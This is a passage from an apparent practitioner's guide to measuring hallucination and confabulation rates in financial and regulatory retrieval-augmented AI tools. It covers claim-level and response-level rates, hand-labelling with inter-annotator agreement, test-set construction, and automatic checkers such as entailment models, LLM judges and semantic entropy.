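| Grounded | Yes | Any |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Verified |
| Unverified | No | Not settled |
| Hallucinated | No | Refuted |

In one hallucinated claim, Kimi K3 reported that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the prices and research it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

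Depending on the configuration, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim. On average across configurations, the share of responses with a hallucinated claim rose from 12.2% on the simplest tasks to 19.6% on the most complex.

The second stage matters because most ungrounded claims were not shown to be false, and many were true. If the audit had counted every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the claims it flagged would have been false alarms that the second stage verified. The highest figure was for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's Codex CLI harness. About 16.2% of its claims were ungrounded, and 14.8% were ungrounded but true. One of these true claims was a textbook explanation that the cost of capital includes both interest to lenders and the return that shareholders require.

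Flagging a true but unsupported statement can fairly be called a false alarm if the aim is to count false statements. That description is less fair for a compliance tool that is supposed to cite a source for everything. A sensible compromise is to write a rule, before labelling starts, that exempts general definitions but counts unsupported figures, dates and obligations.

The strict definition also leaves out three kinds of claim that a firm would want to know about:

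- **Errors copied from a source.** An answer about Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor* put average inflation for 1915–1970 at roughly 3%. The model had retrieved reading notes with that figure, but the book gives about 2.5%. The claim stayed "grounded". Gemini 4 Argon made 38 claims of this kind, against about 45 that counted as hallucinated, so including them would nearly double its total. Northmere's superseded minimum of 9.0% would also escape the count.
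- **Claims that the auditor could not settle.** These made up between 0.72% and 26.00% of all claims. For Seed-2.1-pro, the configuration with the highest share, the strict rate is 2.13%, but it would be 28.13% if every unsettled claim were false.
- **Forecasts and recommendations.** The audit never extracted them, so a reckless recommendation built on accurate figures would not raise the rate.

Seed-2.1-pro's record of tool use was also incomplete, as was the record for another product, DuMate, so some of their "ungrounded" claims may have had support that the auditor never saw. A firm running this kind of audit needs a tool that saves everything it retrieves.

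The definition has a similar effect on the rates measured for legal answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a national civil code. GPT-5 with an embedding search had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 36.2% of its GDPR answers. When only contradicted claims counted, the figure was 5.3%. The comparison is rough, because for some other systems counting only contradicted claims gives the higher rate, which could not happen if both counts used the same labels.

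### From the claim-level rate to the response-level rate

Let h be the claim-level rate and m the number of claims in an answer. If each claim had the same chance of being confabulated, independently of the others, an answer would be free of confabulation with probability (1 − h)^m. The response-level rate would then be

1 − (1 − h)^m

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being confabulated, a 40-claim answer has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of containing at least one confabulation. For a ten-claim answer, the chance is just under 10%. To keep confabulation out of 95% of its 40-claim answers, a tool would need a claim-level rate of about 0.13%, or one claim in 780.

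Real errors are not independent. If a tool reads the wrong column of a report, every ratio and comparison it builds on that figure will be wrong too. A failed search can leave a whole answer without evidence, and some questions are harder than others. In every *AgenticFinBench* configuration, the worst-affected 10% of questions accounted for between 38% and 93% of the hallucinated or unverified claims. Because of this clustering, fewer answers contain an error than the formula predicts. Differences in answer length have the same effect.

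The table compares the formula with what Zhou and colleagues observed for five configurations.

| Configuration | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate if independent | Response-level rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32.1 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 55.7 | 0.20% | 11% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 55% | 41.7% |
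| DuMate | 38.7 | 2.38% | 61% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13% | 65% | 47.0% |

The formula works well when errors are rare and overshoots by 13 to 19 points when they are common. A second formula holds whether or not errors cluster. If k is the average number of confabulated claims in the answers that have any, then

response-level rate = h × m ÷ k

DuMate averaged 0.92 hallucinated claims per answer (2.38% of 38.7). Affected answers had about 2.2 each, so about 42% of answers were affected (0.92 / 2.2). In the example with a 1% rate and 40 claims per answer, the average is 0.4 confabulated claims per answer. If affected answers had two each, 20% of answers would be affected instead of 33%. At most 40% could be affected, which would happen if no answer had more than one.

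DuMate and DeepSeek on Pi have the same response-level rate, but DuMate's claim-level rate is almost four times as high because DeepSeek's answers were three times as long. The response-level rate matters most to someone who forwards whole briefings to clients, while the claim-level rate is more useful to someone who copies single figures into a spreadsheet.

The rate also depends on whether the denominator is single answers or whole conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found a hallucination in 31.4% of 800 question-and-answer pairs and in 40.8% of the 400 conversations they came from. Hallucinations tended to occur in the same conversations, since 53% of conversations would have contained one if the two pairs in each were independent.

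One can calculate the claim-level rate by pooling all claims or by averaging the rates for each answer. Pooling gives long answers more weight. Das and colleagues report 5.6% for GPT-5 with embedding search on the GDPR, apparently by averaging. Pooling their counts of errors per answer gives 97 bad claims in roughly 1,400, or 6.9%. The formula with k requires the pooled rate.

### Labelling answers by hand

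All these rates depend on labels that people have to produce or at least check. In the cardiology study, the audit of 606 automatic flags found that 235 were wrong. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. **Split each answer into claims.** Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three requirements. The claims must follow from the text, cover everything in it that someone could verify, and keep the context that affects the verdict. If an answer gives a ratio of 12.3% for December and the extracted claim drops the date, a labeller may compare it with June's 11.8% and call it false. Splitting has no natural end, since "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains two claims, or more if one counts "California exists". Finer splitting usually adds trivial true claims and lowers the rate. The *AgenticFinBench* rule is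 a good default: one value, event, attribution or mechanism per claim, with its entity, unit and period.

2. **Have two people label every claim independently.** Each should record whether the system's record supports the claim and, separately, whether it is true at the date in question. They should not know which tool or version wrote the answer. Practice helps. When three people marked which sentences contained factual claims, Metropolitansky and Larson saw their agreement rise from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

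3. **Have a third person settle disagreements.** Zhou and colleagues did this with three senior financial experts to test their automatic auditor. A firm should also write down the reason for each decision, so that the next similar case gets the same label.

4. **Grade severity.** In *AgenticFinBench*, a minor error does not weaken what the user asked for, a major one weakens a substantive fact or comparison, and a critical one reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation. The penalties are 3, 12 and 25 points out of 100, and several claims with the same root error incur one penalty. Weights like these are a matter of judgement. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian prescriptions, instead reports a separate count for each level of harm, because a blended rate would hide both the consequences and the number of cases behind it. Counts suit a compliance department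 better, since one critical error may matter more than fifty minor ones.

5. **Report how well the labellers agreed,** using their labels from before the third person stepped in.

The usual measure for the last step is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random, using each label as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

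Suppose two people label 200 claims and each marks ten as confabulated, but only five of those claims are marked by both. They agree on 190 claims, so p_o is 0.95. By chance, both would mark a claim 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then 0.045 ÷ 0.095, or 0.47.

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is rare. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by using Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.94 here. For confabulation, though, the low kappa is useful because it reflects how often the two people disagreed about which claims to mark. They agreed on a third of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked. Reporting those counts next to either measure would prevent most misunderstandings.

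Published agreement between annotators varies with the task. The experts in *AgenticFinBench* reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether the record supported a claim and 0.81 on whether the claim was true. The two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* reached between 0.94 and 0.98, probably because they had verified answers and supporting evidence to check against.

### A worked example with five claims

Suppose the tool answers the analyst's question about Northmere as follows: "The bank's common equity tier 1 ratio was 11.8% at 30 June 2026, compared with 12.3% at 31 December 2025. Its minimum at 30 June was 9.0%, which left 2.8 percentage points of headroom. Northmere has been on Schedule B since 2024." The record of the run contains the half-year report, an old copy of Rule 4.1 with no end date, Rule 4.3 and Schedule B.

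| Claim | Supported by the record? | True? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ratio was 11.8% at 30 June 2026. | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2. The ratio was 12.3% at 31 December 2025. | Yes | Yes | None |
| 3. The minimum was 9.0% at 30 June 2026. | Yes, by the old Rule 4.1 with Rule 4.3 and Schedule B | No, it was 9.5% | Major |
| 4. The headroom was 2.8 points at 30 June 2026. | Yes, by subtraction | No, it was 2.3 points | Major, same cause as claim 3 |
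| 5. Northmere has been on Schedule B since 2024. | No, the schedule gives no dates | Not settled | Minor |

The two labellers could easily disagree about claim 3 if one relies on the cited copy of the rule and the other looks up the version in force on 30 June. The third person would side with the second labeller and note that everyone must check a rule's dates before judging whether a claim is true.

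The same labels produce four different claim-level rates, depending on the definition. Under the strict *AgenticFinBench* definition the rate is zero, because claims 3 and 4 have support in the record and nobody has refuted claim 5. Counting only ungrounded claims gives 20%, and counting only false claims gives 40%. Counting claims that are false or unsupported, the wide sense of confabulation, gives 60%. At the response level, the answer counts as confabulated under every definition except the strict one.

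Claims 3 and 4 are major but not critical errors, because Northmere's ratio of 11.8% meets both the true minimum and the false one. If the ratio had been 9.2%, the same mistake would have been critical, because it would have made a bank in breach of its minimum appear compliant.

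## Building a test set before release

The rate a team measures before release depends heavily on the questions it picks, so a useful test set has to resemble the tool's real work. Ju and Lee's search system, for example, found every governing article for 89.6% of their easiest questions but only 45.9% of the whole set.

### Collecting the questions

The best source of test questions is a log of what people have already asked. If the tool is new, a team can collect questions from a pilot group, searches in the old research system, or emails to the compliance help desk. The team should remove client names but otherwise keep the wording, because real users type things like "Northmere CET1 H1 vs min?" and expect the tool to work out what they mean. FinDER, a public set of financial questions, keeps this kind of wording. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes FinDER's queries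 as full of jargon, abbreviations and ambiguity.

A plain sample of the log would mostly contain common, easy questions, so the team should stratify it by grouping the questions by task and difficulty and taking a set number from each group. Ju and Lee's difficulty scale is useful because it rates a question by the rules behind its answer, not by how hard it sounds. Level 1 questions need one article and have no conditions. Level 2 questions need at least two articles or have a condition. Level 3 mainly covers questions that reach into another document or need four or more articles. Level 4 questions combine a condition with a further complication, such as a second document or a penalty. The Northmere question belongs at level 4 because it combines a condition with a second document.

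If the log has too few hard questions, a model can write variants of real ones, but people need to check the variants closely. Ju and Lee used Gemini 3 Flash to expand 56 official FAQs into 231 questions. A model judge rejected about half of the drafts it received, and a later audit corrected a fault in the recorded references for 38% of the items.

Every question also needs an "as of" date. For the search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), three people checked each question and kept it only if the answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The first two checks are worth copying, but the third would exclude most questions about current rules. A firm should record the date with each question instead, and keep a fixed copy of the document collection. Companies sometimes restate past figures, so a tool that searches today's filings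 can give the corrected number and be marked wrong against last year's answer key.

A record for the Northmere question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What was Northmere's CET1 ratio at the half-year, and what did it need? |
| As-of date | 30 June 2026, using documents frozen on 30 September 2026 |
| Answer | 11.8%, against a minimum of 9.5% |
| Governing passages | Capital table in the half-year report; Rule 4.1 as in force from 1 April 2026; Rule 4.3; Schedule B |
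| Known look-alikes | The column for 31 December 2025; the superseded Rule 4.1 |
| Task and difficulty | Rule with an exception, level 4 |

Recording the passages that govern each question lets the team tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or from how the model interpreted the results.

Experts should then review each record. For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), finance professionals wrote 537 questions, each with an answer, its source documents and a step-by-step solution. A second expert checked each record, and the team corrected or removed any with errors. The written solution makes this review much easier because the reviewer can find the exact step that went wrong.

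A firm should not limit its test set to questions that a model fails. Cheng and colleagues dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That makes sense for a leaderboard that has to distinguish between strong models by how well they use search. In a firm's test set, it would remove easy questions that real users ask and probably make the measured confabulation rate too high.

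### What the public sets can add

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) is the public test set closest to an analyst's daily work. It contains 10,231 questions about listed companies, with answers and supporting evidence. According to Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* page, annotators with finance backgrounds wrote the questions and a senior analyst reviewed their work. Only 150 questions are free to use. *Bad Genius* (2026) divides them into 50 that ask for a figure or ratio, 50 generic analyst questions, such as whether a company pays a dividend, and 50 each written for a specific company. The 150 questions draw on 84 filings, which average 143 pages according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

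Patronus AI reports that in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of a 150-question sample. That figure is now only of historical interest. The free questions have been online for three years, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. The sample also leans towards lookups and calculations. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) reports that nine questions were unusable because their source documents were missing or broken. Of the other 141, 53 asked for a single data point and only two asked what had driven a change. Each question concerns a single filing, so the set can't test comparisons between companies.

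*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether a long answer uses only information from one supplied document. The team hired people to write the prompts, then released 860 and kept 859 private. The documents come from finance, law and other fields, and average 2,500 tokens with a maximum of 32,000. The instructions ruled out prompts that need expert knowledge or mathematics, so the benchmark excludes much of an analyst's work.

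One of its scoring rules is worth borrowing, which is that an answer fails if it doesn't address the request, even if it is fully grounded. For example, a model fails if a user asks why revenue fell and it replies only that the company "faced challenges". Without this rule, a tool that gave vague answers would look safe. Cheng and colleagues later placed the test in a suite with three others, covering search, memory and images. They kept the prompts but changed the judges and the judges' instructions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

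The obvious public test set for regulatory questions is ObliQA, which covers Abu Dhabi regulations. In *RIRAG*, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write the questions from passages in 40 regulatory documents, giving it either one passage or a group of passages on the same topic. A small model then checked whether each passage supported its question, and the team discarded passages that failed. The resulting set has 27,869 questions, 76% of them tied to a single passage.

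Experts from the Abu Dhabi authority reviewed 991 of the questions and accepted all of them as the kind they would expect. They judged 87% of the attached passages relevant, and another 9% relevant but not a direct answer. They apparently did not look for passages the dataset had missed, so a search that finds a valid but unlisted rule would score lower.

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests the software that checks answers, so it can't measure how often a tool confabulates. Ji, Seyler and colleagues began with questions about short pieces of filings, each with a correct or a hallucinated answer, then put each piece into longer stretches of text. Chen and colleagues describe contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. A firm can do the same with its own documents to see whether its tool overlooks evidence in the middle of a long filing.

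Firms can also generate simple questions about numbers automatically. *FAITH* (2025) hides a figure from an annual report and asks the model to restore it from the surrounding text and tables. The hidden figure is the right answer, so nobody has to label the items by hand.

### Questions the sources cannot answer

Some of the questions in the test set must be unanswerable from the documents the tool can search. Models often answer when they lack the evidence, and a test set with only answerable questions can't detect this and would favour a tool that never abstains.

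The usual method is to take an answerable question, remove the passage that answers it and leave similar ones in place. Unrelated passages would make the test easier than real use, where a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. Cho and colleagues worked down a list of passages ranked by similarity to the question and had a model check whether each passage could answer the question alone, and whether it contained or supported the evidence behind the known answer. They kept only passages that met neither condition, and people then inspected every one.

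Checking passages one at a time can miss answers that the tool could derive from several passages, so reviewers need to read the remaining passages together. For example, if a team removes the sentence that gives Northmere's ratio of 11.8%, the tool can still calculate it if one remaining passage gives capital of $5.9 billion and another gives risk-weighted assets of $50 billion. If the tool is an agent that can search repeatedly, the team must remove the evidence from the whole index, including old copies and internal memos that repeat it, and switch off web access.

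The test also depends on which passages the team removes. If the team removes Schedule B but leaves Rule 4.3, which refers to it, a good tool can detect that something is missing and abstain. If the team removes both, nothing in the remaining text suggests an exception, and 8.5% looks like a complete answer. The second test measures whether the document collection is complete, so its results belong in a separate count.

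Other unanswerable questions don't require removing any passages. An analyst might ask for a figure that the bank has not yet published, or about a rule that doesn't exist. When the team does remove passages, it should also keep the original, answerable version of the question in the set. A tool that refuses both versions is too cautious, and one that answers both is guessing when the passages are missing.

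### Planted errors and natural errors

Researchers build some test sets by planting errors in sound answers. These sets are useful for testing a checker, because the researchers know where every error is. They can't be used to measure how often a tool makes errors, because the researchers chose how many to plant.

The mix of errors can also be unrealistic. Cho and colleagues planted 404 errors by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash make small edits to good answers, swap in the wrong passages or replace an answer with a refusal. The table compares these with errors that the same two models made in their own answers and with errors from the live Korean service.

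| Type of error | Planted | Freely generated | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 158 (39%) | 19 (7%) | 45 (20%) |
| Unverifiable | 78 (19%) | 13 (5%) | 82 (37%) |
| Irrelevant | 77 (19%) | 3 (1%) | 21 (9%) |
| False refusal | 52 (13%) | 189 (67%) | 11 (5%) |
| False acceptance | 39 (10%) | 58 (21%) | 65 (29%) |
| Total | 404 | 282 | 224 |

Of the 808 freely generated answers, 282 counted as errors, but only 35 were errors of content. Most of the rest were false refusals by GPT-4o, so this column mainly reflects one model's behaviour. In the live service, where experts confirmed the errors, about two thirds were errors of content. Invented details were the most common kind, with 73 cases, compared with 22 for wrong numbers. A checker trained only on altered figures would be poorly prepared for that service. Cho and colleagues warn that the live mix may shift with the service's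 settings, so another firm shouldn't copy its proportions either.

Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. Chen and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers in PHANTOM average 76.5 words and the sound ones 35.0, so a checker could do fairly well by flagging long answers. Detection also depends on which model plants the errors. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write irrelevant answers, it tended to go off topic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, it more often substituted a nearby fact from the same document, and the detection rate fell to 68%.

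Attempts to plant errors sometimes fail. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to write errors in nine categories, a second check confirmed between 66.3% and 100% of them, depending on the category. Someone therefore has to verify each planted error before counting it.

Planted errors are most realistic when they copy real ones. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. It based its error categories on errors in actual filings and built a test set of 1,300 excerpts with planted errors. A firm can build a smaller test set the same way, using mistakes that pilot users report.

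### Leakage and the closed-book control

Leakage occurs when a system's training or tuning data includes test material. It makes the system appear to perform better than it will on new questions. The ObliQA question set had this problem. *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025) reports a published split of 22,295 questions for training, 2,788 for validation and 2,786 for testing. Deußer and colleagues found that the three parts shared source documents, so a search model could be trained on one question about a passage and then tested on another question with the same passage as its target.

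They fixed this by assigning 32 whole documents to training, six to validation and two to testing. This meant losing 989 questions whose passages fell into different sets, or 3.5% of the total but about 15% of those with several passages. Scores on the new split are not comparable with those published earlier. Cho and colleagues split their data more strictly, by institution, so that no organisation's documents appeared in both the training and test sets.

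A firm can cause leakage without training a model. If its engineers keep adjusting the prompt or search settings until the tool answers the test questions correctly, the score stops predicting performance on new questions. They should tune on a separate development set that uses different documents, and run the real test only on versions they might release.

It is harder to know what the underlying model saw in training. *Finance Agent Benchmark* concentrates on documents from 2024 onwards, after most models' training data ended, but that protection weakens as newer models are trained on later data. Jacovi and colleagues accept that their documents may appear in training data, but argue that their requests are new and that the test measures whether a model keeps to the supplied text. That argument works for a test of grounding, but not for a firm testing whether its search works, because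 a model that remembers Northmere's ratio can give the right number after a failed search.

The team can run a closed-book control, in which the same model answers the same questions without any passages, and compare the two sets of answers. Questions that the model answers correctly both times are weak evidence that retrieval is working. They should stay in the set because real users ask them, but tagged so that the team can report them separately. The control also tests the scoring method. On ObliQA, one automatic metric barely distinguished closed-book answers from those written with passages.

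### A specimen plan for 300 questions

The plan below suits a tool that covers both company filings and financial rules. The counts are a starting point, and a firm should adjust them based on its own logs.

| Group | Questions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One figure from one filing | 50 | Likely to be a common request. Include nearby columns with the wrong period or measure. |
| Comparison or calculation across filings | 45 | Tests several extractions and the arithmetic, which single-filing sets such as FinanceBench don't cover. |
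| One rule without exceptions | 40 | Provides a baseline. Frequent errors here suggest a basic fault. |
| Rule with an exception, schedule or cross-reference | 60 | The largest group, because searches miss the most here. |
| Rule that changed recently | 30 | Ask about dates before the change in 15 questions and after it in the other 15. |
| Open-ended briefing | 25 | Long answers are slow to label. At 40 claims each, these give 1,000 claims. |
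| Unanswerable | 50 | Make 35 by removing passages from questions in the other groups, and 15 about unpublished figures or rules that don't exist. |

No document should supply more than about five questions, or one badly scanned report could distort the result. The team also needs perhaps 60 questions from other documents for development.

Because the plan includes extra hard questions, the raw error rate will differ from the rate users would see. Suppose the tool confabulates on 15 of the 60 questions with exceptions (25%) and on 12 of the other 240 (5%). The raw rate is 27 out of 300, or 9%. If the logs show that only 5% of real questions involve exceptions, the expected rate in use is

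0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 5% = 6%

A full calculation would weight all seven groups in this way. The rates for single groups will be rough, and the sample-size formulas for live monitoring also apply here. In the briefing group, one more bad answer raises the rate by four percentage points, so a team that cares most about briefings should enlarge that group by taking questions from another.

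## Checking claims automatically

Labelling by hand is slow, and a team would have to label a new set of answers for every version it tests. Software can do most of this work. The methods below differ in whether they compare a claim with the retrieved passages, the cited source, a database, or the model's other answers to the same question, so they miss different errors.

### Entailment models

A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. An entailment model is a language model, usually a small one, trained to score whether a passage entails a claim. Guo and colleagues' compliance system uses the entailment model described in *MiniCheck* (2024).

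1. The software pairs a claim from the answer with each retrieved passage.
2. The model gives each pair a support score between 0 and 1.
3. The software keeps the highest score and passes the claim if that score is above 0.5.

The model has only 770 million parameters. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote documents containing both sentences, as examples that support the fact, and documents missing one of them, as examples that don't.

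The small model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets with human labels, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of confabulations caught) and specificity (the share of sound claims passed), so guessing scores 50%. Running the roughly 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4, at 2024 prices. Both models scored only about 59% on one dataset built from expert-written questions.

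The third step is a problem for rulebooks because the model checks each claim against one passage at a time and can pass it only if a single passage supports it. Northmere's minimum of 9.5% has to be worked out from Rule 4.1, Rule 4.3 and Schedule B together, so the model would probably flag the correct answer. *MiniCheck* suggests joining the documents into one input, but its test data did not require combining evidence from several documents. The model was also trained only on English data and does not explain its scores. RePASs, a score for answers to ObliQA questions, also relies on entailment models and has other faults.

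### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same job if its instructions describe the task. It can read all the passages together, add 8.5 and 1.0, and explain its verdict. It costs more per claim, and its verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, turned such verdicts into a score called faithfulness. One prompt tells the judge to break each sentence of the answer into short statements. Another gives it those statements with the retrieved passages and asks for a brief explanation, then a yes or no, on whether the passages support each one. The score is

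F = |V| ÷ |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge found supported. For one answer, 1 − F is the share of ungrounded claims.

The evidence for the score was thin. Es and colleagues tested it on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages, each with one answer written using the page and one written without it. The higher-scoring answer was the one human annotators chose 95% of the time. Telling these answers apart is much easier than finding one wrong threshold in an otherwise sound briefing.

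*FActScore* (2023) had already defined nearly the same ratio: the share of an answer's "atomic facts" that a chosen knowledge source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answered. A tool can raise this score by abstaining more or by stating fewer facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. A rulebook can break all three, because experts may disagree about what an exception covers, a wrong minimum matters far more than a wrong page number, and the index may contain two versions of Rule 4.1.

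Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured faithfulness with the evaluation tool DeepEval, whose score falls only when a claim contradicts the passages. Scores ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 with retrieval and rose to 0.978 without it, because there were no passages to contradict. The Ragas formula should give a score close to zero in that case. Readers of a vendor's faithfulness score need to know whether unsupported claims lower it.

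Splitting answers into claims takes more computation. *MiniCheck* reports that biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. In its tests, splitting sentences further required two to four times as much computation, raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered a small model's by 1.4. A team has to split answers to measure a claim-level rate, but checking whole sentences may be enough for a response-level rate.

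### Citations and figures

A citation check tests whether the source cited for a claim supports it. It can catch a claim attributed to the wrong provision, which a check against all the retrieved passages would miss if another passage supported the claim. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) pairs each claim with its citations and scores both precision (whether the cited sources support the claim) and completeness. A firm that has recorded the governing passages for each test question can measure completeness as the share of those passages that the answer cites. The check takes fairly little computation because it reads only the cited sources, but it cannot detect that a cited rule is out of date unless it also compares dates.

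Software can check figures against structured data instead of the text. The four-part facts that Yin and colleagues used in training (entity, measure, value and date) suit this well because a database lookup needs the same fields. Yin and colleagues treat a fact as invalid if any part is missing, and give the splitting model a dictionary of financial measures. A checker built this way would fetch the value for the stated entity, measure and date and compare it with the answer, allowing for rounding. For a derived figure, such as Northmere's headroom, it would repeat the calculation.

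Lookups take little effort once someone has matched the names in answers to the fields in the database. If a match is wrong, the checker may compare a common equity tier 1 ratio with a total capital ratio and report a false error. Restated figures also cause false errors. Most rules are not in any database, though a compliance team could keep a table of important thresholds with their start and end dates. Chen and colleagues describe FinGround, a system that sorts claims into six financial types and checks each type differently, which seems sensible for a tool that covers both filings and rules.

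### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling means asking the tool the same question several times and looking for answers that change, which requires no source. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues at OATML designed to measure variation in meaning rather than wording.

1. The software asks the model the same question ten times, with a different random seed each time.
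2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. It estimates the probability P(c) of each group c and calculates the entropy.

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The standard version estimates P(c) from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Some vendors don't reveal these probabilities, so a discrete version uses the share of the ten answers in each group instead. OATML found that the discrete version performed about as well.

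Suppose someone asks ten times when Northmere joined Schedule B, and the model answers 2024 five times, 2023 three times and 2025 twice. The entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

If all ten answers had been 2024, the entropy would be zero. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30.

Long answers take more work to check. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. With two questions per claim, a 40-claim briefing would need 240 extra answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler adaptation. It runs the original prompt 25 times, sorts the new answers by whether they support, contradict or ignore the claim, and calculates the entropy over those three groups. If all 25 answers contradict the claim, the entropy is zero and the claim looks safe, so a firm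 that uses this method should also count the contradictions.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one of OATML's examples, the software separated answers that gave only a year from answers that gave the full date, and reported uncertainty where there was none. Financial answers often contain such pairs, like "the half-year" and "30 June 2026".

Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. OATML reported an average of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. But it withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them, so the result may not carry over to RAG. On a different benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reported only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, and 0.825 for its best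 combination of 31 signals.

The method misses errors that the model repeats, though they count as confabulation in the wide sense. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran Llama 3 8B ten times per question and found that all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of hallucinations.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that vary between samples from self-consistent errors, in which the model's default answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

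Models from different families seldom share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answers to another and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations to detect errors. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.874 using only Llama 3.1 70B's activations, up from 0.825 using Qwen's own. The method needs only the text of the answers being checked, so a firm could apply it to a closed commercial model if it had labelled examples to train the classifier.

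A second model helps less when the error comes from the documents. If the search always returns the superseded Rule 4.1, any competent model will calculate 9.0%.

### One answer, five methods

The five-claim answer about Northmere from the labelling example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose it cites the half-year report for claims 1, 2 and 4; the old Rule 4.1, Rule 4.3 and Schedule B for claim 3; and Schedule B alone for claim 5. The recomputation uses the bank's reported data and a dated table of minimum ratios. Each verdict is what the method should produce if it works as designed.

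| Claim | Entailment, one passage at a time | Judge with all passages | Citation check | Recomputation | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ratio of 11.8% in June (true) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Ratio of 12.3% in December (true) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Minimum of 9.0% (false) | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| 4. Headroom of 2.8 points (false) | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |
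| 5. On Schedule B since 2024 (unsupported) | Flag | Flag | Flag | No data | Flag |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The entailment model flags exactly the right claims, but partly by chance. It flags 9.0% because no single passage contains that figure, and it would flag the correct 9.5% for the same reason. The judge works as intended but still passes both false claims, because the old rule supports them. Its faithfulness score would be 0.8, or 1 under DeepEval's definition, because nothing in the passages contradicts any of the five claims.

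Only recomputation detects that the minimum is out of date, because only the dated table contains the current rule. Combining recomputation with the judge would catch all three bad claims here without flagging correct sums.

### How accurate the checkers are on financial text

Cho and colleagues tested language models as judges on their 808 Korean financial answers, half of which contained planted errors. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that contained an error, recall is another name for sensitivity, and F1 combines precision and recall.

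| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.912 | 0.795 | 0.849 |
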